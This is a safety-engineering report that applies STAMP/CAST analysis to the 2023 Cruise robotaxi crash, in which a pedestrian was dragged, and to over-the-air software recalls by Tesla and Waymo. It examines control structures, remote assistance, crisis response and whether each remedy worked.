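After a Cruise driverless taxi hit someone, its software estimated what kind of collision had occurred and, for the less serious kinds, pulled the car over to the side of the road. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise taxi pulled over while a woman was lying under it.

The pedestrian walked into a crosswalk near Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco against a "Do Not Walk" signal and stopped partway across, in front of a Nissan. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the next lane, in front of the empty Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and almost immediately drove on, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m). The Nissan's driver fled. The woman survived with severe injuries.

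### Who paid for the evidence

Most of the public evidence comes from two reports that Cruise commissioned. After California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, the company hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine the events and Cruise's dealings with regulators and the press. It also hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause. Cruise filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission in January 2024 (Cruise, 2024).

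Quinn Emanuel collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. The firm interviewed no regulators and never spoke to the two remote staff whose accounts matter most. Exponent inspected the car and went through its data frame by frame, but relied on Cruise for that data. Long redactions in the public version of Exponent's report cover most of the design of the collision detector and Cruise's reasoning about where a car may pull over. Neither firm assessed Cruise's safety processes.

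Philip Koopman used these reports for two papers. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges the timelines scattered through them and draws lessons for engineers and operators. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) gives a shorter account for reliability engineers. Koopman advises readers to presume that a law firm paid by Cruise resolved any ambiguity in Cruise's favour. That presumption is sensible for judgements such as what a human driver could have done, but it matters less for the speeds and times. Several of the findings are also damaging to Cruise.

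Koopman does not use CAST. He refers readers to Mary "Missy" Cummings's commentary on the Quinn Emanuel report for another view of the poor coordination inside Cruise. Cummings also co-wrote the study that tested the three hired Teslas. The control structure and the reading of each controller below are this report's own, made by applying CAST to the two firms' findings.

### The control structure without a driver

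| Controller and what it controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Software controls car | Steering, braking, motor power, choice of stop after a collision | Cameras, lidar (laser ranging), wheel speeds, accelerometers, a stored map |
| Remote assistance controls software | Guidance when the car asks for it, instructions to stay still | Short video clips, live pictures and sound |
| Fleet operations controls stopped cars | Securing and recovering the car | The street itself, photographs |
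| Crisis team controls the company's response | Severity rating, calling in staff, briefings | Reports from remote and field staff, video, the car's logs |
| Engineers control software | Collision rules, maps, new software | Logs, tests, reports of incidents |
| Management controls fleet, engineers and crisis team | Whether cars run, priorities, public statements | Briefings, engineering analyses, press coverage |

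General Motors, which owned about 79% of Cruise's holding company, and the regulators are above Cruise's management in the control structure. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise largely ran itself.

Without a driver, software or other people have to do the driver's jobs. A driver who runs someone over feels the bump, stops, gets out to look and calls an ambulance. At Cruise, the software had to detect the bump and decide whether to remain stopped, and remote staff or contractors could look. In practice, nobody seems to have been responsible for calling an ambulance, because Koopman found no indication that anyone working for Cruise contacted the emergency services. A bystander called them two minutes after the crash.

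The nearest published STAMP work, Pimentel and Guska's *Using STAMP for the Modeling and Control of Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026), starts from a different failure, in which a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025 left Waymo's robotaxis standing at junctions. In its control structure, a fleet operator directs remote operators, who direct the cars entirely by wireless. The paper treats what a remote operator sees through a car's cameras as a separate feedback channel, because standard STAMP implicitly assumes that feedback comes from sensors and electronics.

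That structure fits Cruise fairly well, but the unsafe control actions listed in the study do not. They are a car driving too timidly and a remote operator giving wrong information, such as reporting a red light as green. A study that starts from blocked junctions will tend to treat a stopped car as the problem, but the danger in the Cruise crash came from the car moving when it should have stayed stopped.

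### The crash second by second

Exponent measured time from the moment the Cruise car touched the pedestrian. The last column restates its findings as the software's process model.

| Seconds | What happened | Software's process model |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | The car detects the woman as it approaches the junction. | A pedestrian, tracked correctly |
| −7.9 | She steps into the far crosswalk. The car is accelerating through about 5.5 mph. | She will soon cross the lane |
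| −5.3 | She leaves the car's lane. The car is doing about 13.5 mph. | The lane is clear |
| −4.7 | She stops in front of the Nissan. | Her path and the Nissan's could meet, but the planner does not consider a collision between them |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking. The Cruise car is doing 17.6 mph. | Neither of them will enter the lane |
| −2.0 | The Nissan is carrying her along on its bonnet and roof. | The track of her drops out, then comes and goes |
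| −0.78 | She lands in the lane, 21.5 feet (6.5 m) from the point of contact. The car is doing 18.4 mph. | No steady track |
| −0.25 | The car starts to brake and steer right, from 19.1 mph. | Something unidentified is in the way |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph. | An object has struck the side |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her. | No change |
| 1.78 | The car stops. | A side impact, so pull over |
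| 1.83 | The car moves off again, reaching 7.7 mph. | No person in the way |
| 5.8 | The left rear wheel has fallen out of step with the others. | The car has a malfunction and must stop |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good. | No pedestrian tracked |

Exponent found that the car last classified the pedestrian correctly 0.3 seconds before hitting her, and never tracked her again. Summaries of the sequence can easily obscure this. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported Exponent's finding that the car accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan, which was true only until the Nissan hit her. Cruise's talking points went further, stating that the car "detected the pedestrian at all times", according to The Autopian's *Internal report shows Cruise didn't think its robotaxi dragging a pedestrian was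 a big enough deal to fix the cars*.

Exponent identified no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Koopman calls the problem a functional insufficiency, an engineering term for a system that works as designed but cannot cope with the situation. The software could not represent what happens to a person right after another car hits them.

### Could the car have avoided hitting her?

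Koopman argues that the car had several chances to avoid the first contact or soften it:

- It could have slowed while she was crossing its lane. It more than doubled its speed in those 2.6 seconds, because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived.
- It could have slowed when her path and the Nissan's began to converge, nearly five seconds before contact.
- It could have treated the Nissan hitting her as a danger to itself, since nobody can predict where a person will land.
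- It could have braked the instant she landed in its lane.

The last of these is the weakest. Exponent calculated that to miss her completely, the car needed to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, which was when she landed. The software would have had to react instantly, but it took about half a second. A quicker response would probably have reduced her injuries, but Exponent did not calculate by how much.

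Driving more slowly would have helped far more. If the car had held 13.5 mph, its speed when she left its lane, it would have covered 27 metres between that moment and her landing, rather than the roughly 34 metres calculated from Exponent's published speeds. It would then have been 13 metres from the point of contact instead of 6.5. With the same half-second delay, it would still have had nearly 10 metres in which to stop, and braking hard from that speed takes about five. This assumes that the Nissan would have thrown her to the same place, but the margin allows for a fair amount of error.

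Koopman adds that accelerating towards a pedestrian in a crosswalk may have broken California law. The passage he quotes requires a driver to "reduce the speed of the vehicle or take any other action" necessary to protect the pedestrian. The car had shifted to the right in its lane 4.6 seconds before contact, which could arguably count as such an action, but there was a case for slowing down whatever the law required.

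Most careful drivers would slow down beside someone stranded in traffic, and a car can do the same without predicting that the pedestrian will fly over another car and land in the next lane. That outcome is hard to predict, and some of Cruise's staff thought it unreasonable to expect the car to foresee any of what happened. One called a regulator's question about it an "insane hypothetical".

Cruise's main defence was that a human driver in a Nissan hit the woman first and fled. Quinn Emanuel wrote that the accident would never have occurred otherwise, and the police considered the Nissan's driver most at fault. Exponent put the typical reaction time for an unexpected hazard at night at 2 to 3 seconds, and the time needed to brake to a stop at another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. Only 2.9 seconds passed between the two impacts, so Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver in the Cruise car's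 place would probably not have avoided her either.

The conclusion is probably right for most drivers, but the comparison makes the task look harder than it was. A car braking to a stop covers about half the distance it would cover in the same time at constant speed, so the driver did not need to stop completely within the 2.9 seconds. Someone who reacted to the first impact in 2 seconds would have started braking 0.9 seconds before contact, slightly ahead of the 0.78-second limit Exponent set for the car. A quick driver who saw the Nissan hit the pedestrian might just have stopped in time.

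Koopman also objects that Exponent judges the car by inconsistent standards, crediting it with superhuman confidence when it accelerates towards a pedestrian but comparing it with an ordinary human driver when it reacts late. Companies often promote driverless cars for their wide sensor coverage and fast reactions, but neither helped much in this crash.

The Cruise car compares poorly with a human driver after the first contact. Exponent wrote that an alert and attentive driver would have known there had been an impact of some sort and would not have driven on without investigating. The Nissan had stopped by then, so its driver had no influence on what the Cruise car did next.

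### Why the car moved again

Cruise's collision detector sorted objects into vehicles and everything else, and treated everything else as a possible person, so losing track of what the object was did not affect the car's response. The response depended on where the object was, and the detector lost track of that too. According to Exponent, the detector worked out the location of an impact from the last available tracking data. Just before contact, the car's bodywork hid most of the woman from the lidar sensors, leaving only a raised leg that pointed towards the next lane, so the software placed her at the side of the car.

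The car would have made an emergency stop for a frontal collision with a possible person, but for a side collision it made an "outermost lane stop", which means moving to the lane nearest the kerb. It was already in that lane, but the stored map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software calculated that the car had further to go.

The manoeuvre was meant to reach a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that this term means less than it appears to, because the SAE standard defines it only as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. A car with a flat tyre in a busy lane can reach this state by moving to the kerb, which protects the car, its passengers and the traffic behind. But moving does not protect a person under the car, who is safest if it stays where it is.

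In STPA terms, pulling over was an unsafe control action because the software gave the command when it was dangerous to do so. The stop before it was also unsafe because it ended after about 0.05 seconds, too soon for anyone to check anything.

The software also received several signs that something was wrong. The anti-lock brakes activated as the front wheel ran over her. Two seconds into the drag, the traction control intervened because her body resisted the car's movement. Her feet and lower legs were visible to the left side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them without recognising what they were. Koopman suspects that its training data contained no pictures of legs sticking out from under the car. He notes that the car did not need an extra sensor underneath to avoid this drag, because the camera had already recorded her legs.

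The car finally stopped because it detected what looked like a malfunction. The pedestrian's body had held back the left rear wheel, and the mismatch between the wheels put the car into a degraded state meant for a car with a fault. Exponent calls this an "immediate stop", though it took another three seconds. Otherwise, the car might have kept looking for a place to stop for up to 100 feet (30 m), or a full block.

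Exponent names the wrong side-impact classification as the root cause of the movement, with the map error as a contributing factor. A CAST analyst would also ask why an uncertain classification was enough to set the car moving. The engineers were responsible for that rule. Their reasons are redacted, but Koopman thinks Cruise may have programmed the immediate pull-over in response to criticism of robotaxis. They had been blocking San Francisco's streets for months, and emergency responders had made dozens of complaints. In August 2023, the state had asked Cruise to cut its fleet after a collision with a fire engine.

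If so, the engineers were getting constant feedback about stopped cars but almost none about cars moving with someone underneath, because by Cruise's count none of its cars had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. A rule that cleared the lane quickly would have looked like an improvement to them. An investigator with access to Cruise should ask whether anyone had listed a trapped pedestrian as a hazard of the manoeuvre and, if so, who accepted the risk.

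### What the remote staff saw

Contractors in Arizona staffed Cruise's remote assistance centre. Koopman explains that they intervened only when a car sent a request for help. They did not drive the cars or watch them continuously. After this collision, the car sent a request but moved off without waiting for a reply.

Remote staff connected to the car's video and sound within about five seconds of the impact, according to Koopman's merged timeline. One later described seeing the pedestrian "flung onto hood of AV" and added, "You could see and hear the bumps." A second saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Both accounts are second-hand, from notes a Cruise employee made on 10 and 12 October. Quinn Emanuel learned of the two people only after Cruise had laid off about a quarter of its staff in December. One declined an interview and the other did not reply.

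The Autopian asked why nobody in the centre halted the manoeuvre, and whether there would have been time. There probably was not. The car started to move 1.83 seconds after the impact, and at 5.8 seconds it entered the degraded state that stopped it. Someone who connected at five seconds and reacted in 1.1 seconds, the fastest time Exponent cites for a hazard a driver expects, would have given the command at 6.1 seconds, after the car had started to stop. The video may also have been slightly delayed.

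In a meeting the next morning, Matthew Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, planned to explain that the car had moved because the collision was rated as minor. In its report, Quinn Emanuel confusingly attributes that rating to remote assistance. The car moved within a twentieth of a second of stopping, too soon for a remote assistant to have made that judgement, so the software must have made it.

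Remote assistance was therefore only nominally a controller during the critical seconds. Its staff had good feedback and an accurate process model, but the software made the decision without them, which largely explains why they did not act during the drag. Their actions afterwards are harder to understand. They kept the car still when firefighters asked them to over its voice link, but they apparently did not call for an ambulance, and what they had seen did not reach the people managing the crisis.

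### Six hours to reach the crisis team

At 9:32 p.m., three minutes after the crash, the Cruise car sent a 14-second video. It showed the Nissan hitting the woman and throwing her in front of the Cruise car, but ended before the pull-over. At 9:49, when rescuers were already at the scene, the incident team rated the crash as a minor collision. Nobody has explained this rating. Cruise raised it to the highest level at 11:31 and only then called in up to 200 more people.

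Information about the drag existed in three places that night, and each had its own obstacle:

- **Remote assistance.** Quinn Emanuel found no sign that anyone at Cruise spoke to the remote staff who had been connected to the car until an internal review more than a week later.
- **The street.** A contractor took more than 100 photographs and videos, and noticed blood and skin two to three car lengths behind the car. Cruise told him to bring his phone in rather than post the pictures to the usual channel, which he took to be for the woman's privacy. The pictures were in a company database by 2:23 a.m., but nobody opened the database until 5:11.
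- **The car's log.** A 45-second video of the whole event was ready at 2:14 a.m. Cruise's system notified staff only once it had processed all of the car's data, at 6:28.

The first clear message came at 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the crash. Wood had looked at the remote assistance data, which had been in Arizona since the first minute, and told the 77 people in the crisis channel that the car had driven on after stopping. When a colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under the car as it moved, he replied, "I believe so".

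Two employees remembered an earlier discussion of the dragging in the online crisis meeting, though neither could say who had taken part. Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any employee knew about the dragging that night. Some people working for Cruise knew within minutes, but Koopman warns that statements about "employees" exclude contractors, and the remote staff and many of those at the scene were contractors.

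The crisis team was responsible for establishing what had happened, but it spent most of the night dealing with the press. Early news reports blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan, and the team had a 14-second video clip that proved them wrong. In the team's process model, the car was not to blame for the accident, had stopped at once and was now getting unfair coverage, and the clip supported all of this. One executive wrote that the company was "under siege". To people in that position, correcting the record would have seemed more urgent than asking the remote staff what they had seen.

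The team's organisation made the mistake harder to correct. Cruise had a playbook for serious incidents, but an employee said staff abandoned it as "too manually intensive". More than 200 people came and went, and Quinn Emanuel concluded that nobody was in charge. Koopman recommends scripting exactly what remote staff must pass on and to whom, logging it, and rehearsing the whole response, contractors included. He also recommends giving crisis communications to someone with no stake in the company's story.

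Management had better information. By 12:40 p.m. on 3 October, engineers had shown senior leaders a chart of the dragging and asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided against it. Vogt reportedly called the crash an extremely rare "edge case", and both men pointed to the cars' overall record. They disbanded the crisis team that evening.

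The record supported them less than it seemed to. It contained one pedestrian injury in five million miles, and the standard 95% range for a single event extends to about 5.6 events, so the true rate could have been as high as one in 900,000 miles. The average also gives no information about the software rule that had caused the dragging. The other cars had the same rule and would respond to the same mistake in the same way. Koopman argues that a company should routinely take its fleet off the road after any severe injury. Cruise kept its driverless cars running until the state suspended its permits three weeks after the crash, partly because of what Cruise had told officials about the dragging. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars.

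### Which changes would have prevented the drag?

The table tests each change against the timeline, supposing that everything else had stayed the same.

| Change | First contact | Drag |
|---|---|---|
| The Nissan's driver brakes for the pedestrian | Prevented | Prevented |
| The Cruise car holds 13.5 mph beside her | Probably prevented | Probably prevented, since there would have been no contact |
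| The Cruise car brakes half a second sooner | Less severe | Uncertain |
| The software classes the impact as frontal | Unchanged | Prevented |
| The map has the lane edge in the right place | Unchanged | Probably prevented |
| The software recognises her legs in the side camera | Unchanged | Prevented or cut short |
| The car waits for remote staff before moving | Unchanged | Very probably prevented |
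| A safety driver sits in the car | Possibly prevented | Prevented or cut short |
| The crisis team learns of the drag that night | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Several of these measures would have worked only in this crash. A correct map would have kept the car in place only because it was already in the outermost lane. A car in the inner lane that misclassified the impact in the same way could still have moved to the outermost lane with someone underneath. Better classification of impacts would cover more cases, but it depends on the sensors when they are least reliable, with a person pressed against the bodywork.

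Waiting for remote staff avoids that weakness because the car can wait without locating the person. It only has to detect that it has hit something that might be a person, which the software did correctly. Koopman thinks a brief wait is justified whatever the public pressure to clear the road. The remote staff had seen the woman on the bonnet, so it is hard to imagine them approving the manoeuvre.

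While waiting for approval, a car that had hit a plastic bin would block its lane. In a blackout like the one Pimentel and Guska studied, with the network down and staff overloaded, many cars could be waiting at once. Remote staff would also need to see the space along and under the car, because approving a move is dangerous if the picture shows only the empty road ahead. Even so, a blocked lane is usually less harmful than a dragged pedestrian, and firefighters can direct the remote staff of a stationary car, as they did that night.

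Koopman's more radical proposal is to keep a safety driver in the car while the technology is in development. He thinks Cruise removed its safety drivers too early and should have taken the many earlier incidents of blocked emergency vehicles as a warning. With Exponent's reaction time of 1.5 seconds, a safety driver would have taken control before the car set off again, 1.83 seconds after the impact. A driver who took 3 seconds would have let it move for just over a second. In either case, the driver would probably have called an ambulance.

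Koopman also thinks a safety driver might have slowed the car before the first contact. That is less certain, because the driver would have to be paying close attention after watching the car drive well for hours, and supervisors of automated driving are often poor at this. By contrast, even a bored supervisor would notice a bump under the front wheel. Koopman would accept, for now, that safety drivers are expensive and that a taxi with one is not yet driverless. A company that will not accept this must get somebody else to check under the car, and make the car wait until they have done it.

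## Analysing software updates sent to cars already on the road

Cruise eventually sent its cars new software to change the rule that had made one of its taxis pull over with a woman underneath. An over-the-air update is often a carmaker's quickest repair because it can reach thousands or even millions of cars within days, without anyone visiting a garage.

In a control structure, an update is a control action by the maker on the driving software. It also changes the system that other people are trying to control. Drivers, police officers and remote assistants still have a process model of the old version, and the maker's hazard analysis describes software that no longer runs in the car. Keeping these models and the analysis current is hard when updates are frequent. The Teslas in Mueller and colleagues' study, for example, went through a dozen software versions.

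Leveson calls this problem *asynchronous evolution*, a term she takes from the psychologist Jacques Leplat. One part of a system changes, and related parts that should change with it do not. One of her examples is the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up shortly after its first launch in 1996. Its engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4, although the new rocket flew a different path.

Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, extend STPA to systems that change their own behaviour while in use. They separate the *managed* system, which does the work, from the *managing* system, which decides when and how to change it. Their complaint about earlier hazard analyses is that these examine only the managed system and overlook the chance that the managing one creates the hazard. They sort changes into four types:

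- **Type 0** leaves safety-critical functions alone.
- **Type I** selects from options that engineers have already shown to be safe in all conditions.
- **Type II** selects from options that are safe only in certain conditions, so the system must check those conditions first.
- **Type III** covers changes that nobody can show to be safe in advance.

An update written by engineers is not self-adaptation in this sense, but an analyst can treat it as such by counting the company's release process as the managing system. A new colour for the map is Type 0. A rule that keeps robotaxis off certain roads in heavy rain resembles Type II. A change to how the software predicts the movements of other road users is probably closest to Type III, because nobody can list every situation where the new predictions will matter. Diemert and Weber tried their method on three systems from the research literature,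 which shows that analysts can apply it but not that it finds hazards other methods miss.

### From field data to a check of the effect

A carmaker that corrects its cars through software updates runs its own slow control loop. The steps and failures below come from applying STAMP to that loop.

| Step | What should happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Field data | The maker learns of dangerous behaviour from logs, complaints, crashes and police reports | The logs omit what matters, or the reports reach staff who cannot act on them |
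| Decision | Someone weighs the risk and chooses to restrict the cars, update them or carry on | A good average record hides a rare but severe fault |
| Test | Engineers check that the change removes the fault and adds no new one | They test the part they changed but not the parts that depend on it |
| Release | Every car gets the software, and people who relied on the old behaviour learn what is different | Some cars keep the old version, or a setting lets the driver undo the change |
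| Check of effect | The maker compares dangerous events per mile before and after | The maker counts installations, or only events with the cause it already knows |

Releasing an update in stages helps because a new fault reaches a few cars first. But two cars of the same model can then behave differently on the same street, and a police officer or a passenger can't tell which version is running.

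### The 2023 Autopilot recall

Tesla filed the Autopilot recall, which covered 2,031,220 cars, on 12 December 2023, eight weeks after NHTSA began discussing its crash investigation findings with the company. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) sets out the five parts of the remedy. The last column combines NHTSA's observations with some inference.

| Problem | What the update added | Limit of the change |
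|---|---|---|
| The driver is confused about what is switched on | An option to start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk. With it, a steering override also cancels the cruise control | Off by default in cars already on the road |
| Autopilot works off highways | Stricter checks on attention near traffic lights and signs | Autopilot still works off highways |
| The driver stops attending as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring just after activation | Tesla later changed its sensitivity |
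| The driver stops attending later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on the cabin camera | The suspension comes only after repeated lapses |
| Warnings are hard to notice | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y | The driver must be looking towards the screen |

The one-pull option addresses the crashes in which drivers had switched off Autosteer by accident. In the older two-pull mode, nudging the wheel cancels the steering but not the cruise control, so the car keeps its speed and can feel as though Autopilot is still on. With one-pull activation, the same nudge cancels both and the car slows noticeably. This feedback could correct a driver's mistaken process model. But owners had to find the option in a menu and could switch it off again, and NHTSA's testers could change it while driving.

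Tesla responded to the use of Autopilot off highways by increasing driver monitoring. It did not limit the system by road type, a safeguard the NTSB had requested since 2017, which would have prevented Autopilot from engaging on unsuitable roads.

On 25 April 2024, the day NHTSA closed its crash investigation, it opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes after the remedy, with no injuries listed. By type, they look much like the 467 crashes in the earlier investigation:

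| Type of crash | Before: share of 467 | After: number | After: share of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal collision | 45% | 9 | 45% |
| Loss of grip | 31% | 6 | 30% |
| Steering cancelled by accident | 24% | 5 | 25% |

The close match between the shares is little evidence of how well the update worked. Halving all three types of crash would also have left the shares unchanged, and with only 20 crashes they could easily have matched by chance. The five accidental cancellations are more informative. NHTSA classified them as crashes in which the cruise control stayed on, which the one-pull option was meant to prevent, so presumably the option was either off in those cars or didn't work.

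NHTSA's test centre also ran tests with the cabin camera covered and found that the update made no difference to when the warnings began. The stricter monitoring may therefore depend on the camera. If it does, older cars without one would have gained less from the update.

To judge the remedy, NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the update. It also asked how many cars had the one-pull option active and whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes each change would prevent. With the mileage figures, NHTSA could compare crashes per mile between the two groups, though drivers who install updates promptly may differ from those who wait.

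According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of those recalled, had the remedy by the end of 2025. A conventional recall, which requires owners to book a repair, would rarely reach that rate. But the public figures cover only installation, so they include cars whose owners never switched on the one-pull option. The inquiry into the remedy appears to have still been open in late 2026, more than two and a half years after it began.

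Some updates depend much less on the driver. Quartz (2026) reports that Tesla used a remote fix in a recall of about 376,000 cars with failing power steering, and that NHTSA later closed its analysis in June 2026. The fix acts on voltages and circuit boards and works whether or not the owner knows about it. The effect of the Autopilot update is much harder to predict from a software test because the update had to change what two million drivers did and believed.

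### Cruise: the fix that came after the fleet had stopped

The documents for Cruise's recall of 950 cars appeared on 8 November 2023, 37 days after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Krisher (2023) reports in *GM's Cruise self-driving unit is recalling all its cars to update software* that the new software would keep a car stationary after a similar collision. Cruise had already installed it in test cars with safety drivers and promised to install it in the driverless cars before they returned to service.

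Cruise's leaders had decided not to ground the fleet, so the driverless cars ran on the old software for three weeks, until California suspended their permits. The update was ready only after the driverless fleet was parked, too late to protect people who encountered the cars during those weeks.

An update takes time to write and test, and the company has to decide how to operate its cars in the meantime. Cruise treated this as a choice between accepting a rare hazard and losing its service. A temporary rule that kept a car stopped after any collision that might have involved a person might have been a third option, though it would have blocked more lanes. An analyst with access to Cruise should ask whether anyone proposed such a rule, how long it would have taken to test and who rejected it.

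Cruise estimated that without the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles without a driver and had one such crash. At one crash per 10 million miles, the chance of at least one in five million is about 39%:

1 − e^(−5/10) ≈ 0.39

At one per 100 million miles, the chance falls to about 5%, so if the safer end of the range is right, Cruise was rather unlucky.

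General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service in December 2024, before driverless rides had resumed. Cruise's engineers could test the new rule in simulation and with safety drivers, but they never reached the last step of the loop, which was to check the rule on the driverless fleet in ordinary service.

### Waymo: school buses, floods and closed lanes

Waymo owns its cars and can update or restrict them without asking a customer. Between December 2025 and November 2026, it filed at least five recalls for driving behaviour.

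| Recall filed | Cars | Behaviour | Remedy | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Passing stopped school buses | Software, 5–17 November 2025 | Violations continued, and NHTSA is examining the fix |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowing but not stopping for floodwater on faster roads | Limits on where and when the cars drive, from 20 April | The filing promised a final fix later |
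| July 2026 | 3,871 | Entering freeway construction zones | Software, 16–29 June 2026 | Cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving | No final fix |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Not staying stopped for police hand signals | Software, already installed at filing | Too early to judge |

According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the school-bus fault began with a software update in August 2025. Waymo's cars had long had a rule to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. The update changed how the cars predicted the intentions of other road users. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the path. The old rule and the new predictions were each reasonable, but together they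 caused a car to pass a bus with its stop arm out, which is a clear example of asynchronous evolution.

The first known event took place on 22 September, and the fix reached the last car eight weeks later. Waymo decided on 30 October to send an update outside its normal schedule, and cars began to receive it six days later. The company knew of 12 related traffic citations, the last on 14 November, and no collisions. It filed the recall on 10 December, 23 days after finishing the repair.

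Waymo considered the fixes sufficient and declined Texas authorities' request to suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The Austin school district disagreed, writing that the updates were "clearly not working as intended" in a letter quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. The district had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, including five in November and one on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. Some of the November violations may have involved cars that had not yet been updated, but the one on 1 December came two weeks after the last installation.

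Waymo's filing and the district's count are compatible. The filing lists citations that Waymo linked to one cause, the rule about obstructing other vehicles. The district counted every Waymo car that its cameras recorded passing a bus, whatever the reason. A company can remove one cause completely and still leave the hazard, because another cause can lead to the same unsafe control action.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes a Waymo car that stopped correctly for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car sent a query to remote assistance about whether the bus had active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

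The unsafe control action was again a stop that ended too soon, but this time a remote agent had supplied the wrong information. The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered incorrectly. Four other vehicles had already driven past the bus, which may have led the agent to think its signals were off. An analyst should ask whether this happened, what the video showed, and how long the agent had to look at it. The analyst should also ask whether the November update made cars request help more often. If it did, Waymo would have been relying more on its remote staff and would have needed to change their training and displays at the same time.

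In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Waymo's software fix for school bus violations, covering 2,895 cars. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Violations therefore continued, but this doesn't show whether the fix helped, because NHTSA kept the totals confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

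Knowing that "most" of the incidents came after the fix does not show whether their weekly rate rose or fell. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete. If NHTSA's count runs up to the opening of the inquiry, it includes roughly 35 school weeks after the fix. With an unchanged weekly rate, about 80% of the incidents would fall in the later period (35 of 44 weeks). A share of 90% would therefore imply that the weekly rate had risen, while a share of 55% would imply that it had dropped by more than two-thirds. Growth in Waymo's service would make the drop per mile even larger.

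Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026. That would be an improvement, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and someone else issues a ticket. The published counts for Austin also differ. Bot Mutiny found eight citations in NHTSA's summary, while the district reported 19 violations. A better measure would be the number of violations recorded by the buses' cameras, divided by the number of times a Waymo car met a stopped bus.

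The freeway recall has a clearer outcome. In April and May 2026, 13 Waymo cars entered construction zones in Arizona and California, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving, changed how the software ranks construction zones against other hazards, and began returning to freeways on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars then had eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused an injury or a collision.

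California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. It said the incursions had recurred despite the earlier restriction and corrections, according to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. Nobody has published the freeway mileage needed to compare the rates, but 11 incidents in six weeks show that the summer update had not solved the problem.

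Waymo's quickest corrections were restrictions on where and when its cars could drive. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that one car drove slowly into a flooded section of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026, and that Waymo changed its maps and weather rules the same day. These changes kept the operational design domain smaller until engineers could improve the software. A restriction is easier to check than a new driving rule because it removes situations and adds none, except for extra traffic on other roads. However, the company must be able to predict where the hazard will be, which is easier for a freeway than for a flood or a school bus.

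In the Cruise, school-bus and construction-zone faults, the software caused a worse problem while acting to avoid a lesser one, such as blocking traffic. Each repair reordered the software's priorities, which can bring the original problem back. For example, a car that now stays stopped for a school bus may be slower to make way for an ambulance, and a test limited to school buses would not detect that delay.

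### When an update counts as a recall

In the United States, a recall is a legal notice that a vehicle has a safety defect, together with a free remedy. Elon Musk has called the word anachronistic for software sent over the air, and it does mislead people who assume the car must go to a dealer. But the regulator and the public need the notice to learn what was wrong, because the software cannot show them.

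The dispute became public in 2021. That August, NHTSA opened an investigation into Teslas that had hit vehicles at emergency scenes while on Autopilot. In September, Tesla sent an update to help its cars detect flashing emergency lights in the dark, without declaring a recall. NHTSA wrote in October to ask why, reminding Tesla that a manufacturer must file a recall when an update corrects a defect that poses an unreasonable safety risk. Tesla did not file one for that update. NHTSA later expanded the investigation, which ended with the Autopilot recall two years later.

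Tesla could reasonably argue that an update does not necessarily repair a defect if it makes a car better at something no other maker's car does well. If every improvement counted as admitting a defect, makers might delay improvements or issue so many trivial notices that important ones are missed. Tesla's update to recognise emergency lights at night could be a new feature, but it looks much more like a repair because it arrived a month after the regulator started asking about crashes at emergency scenes.

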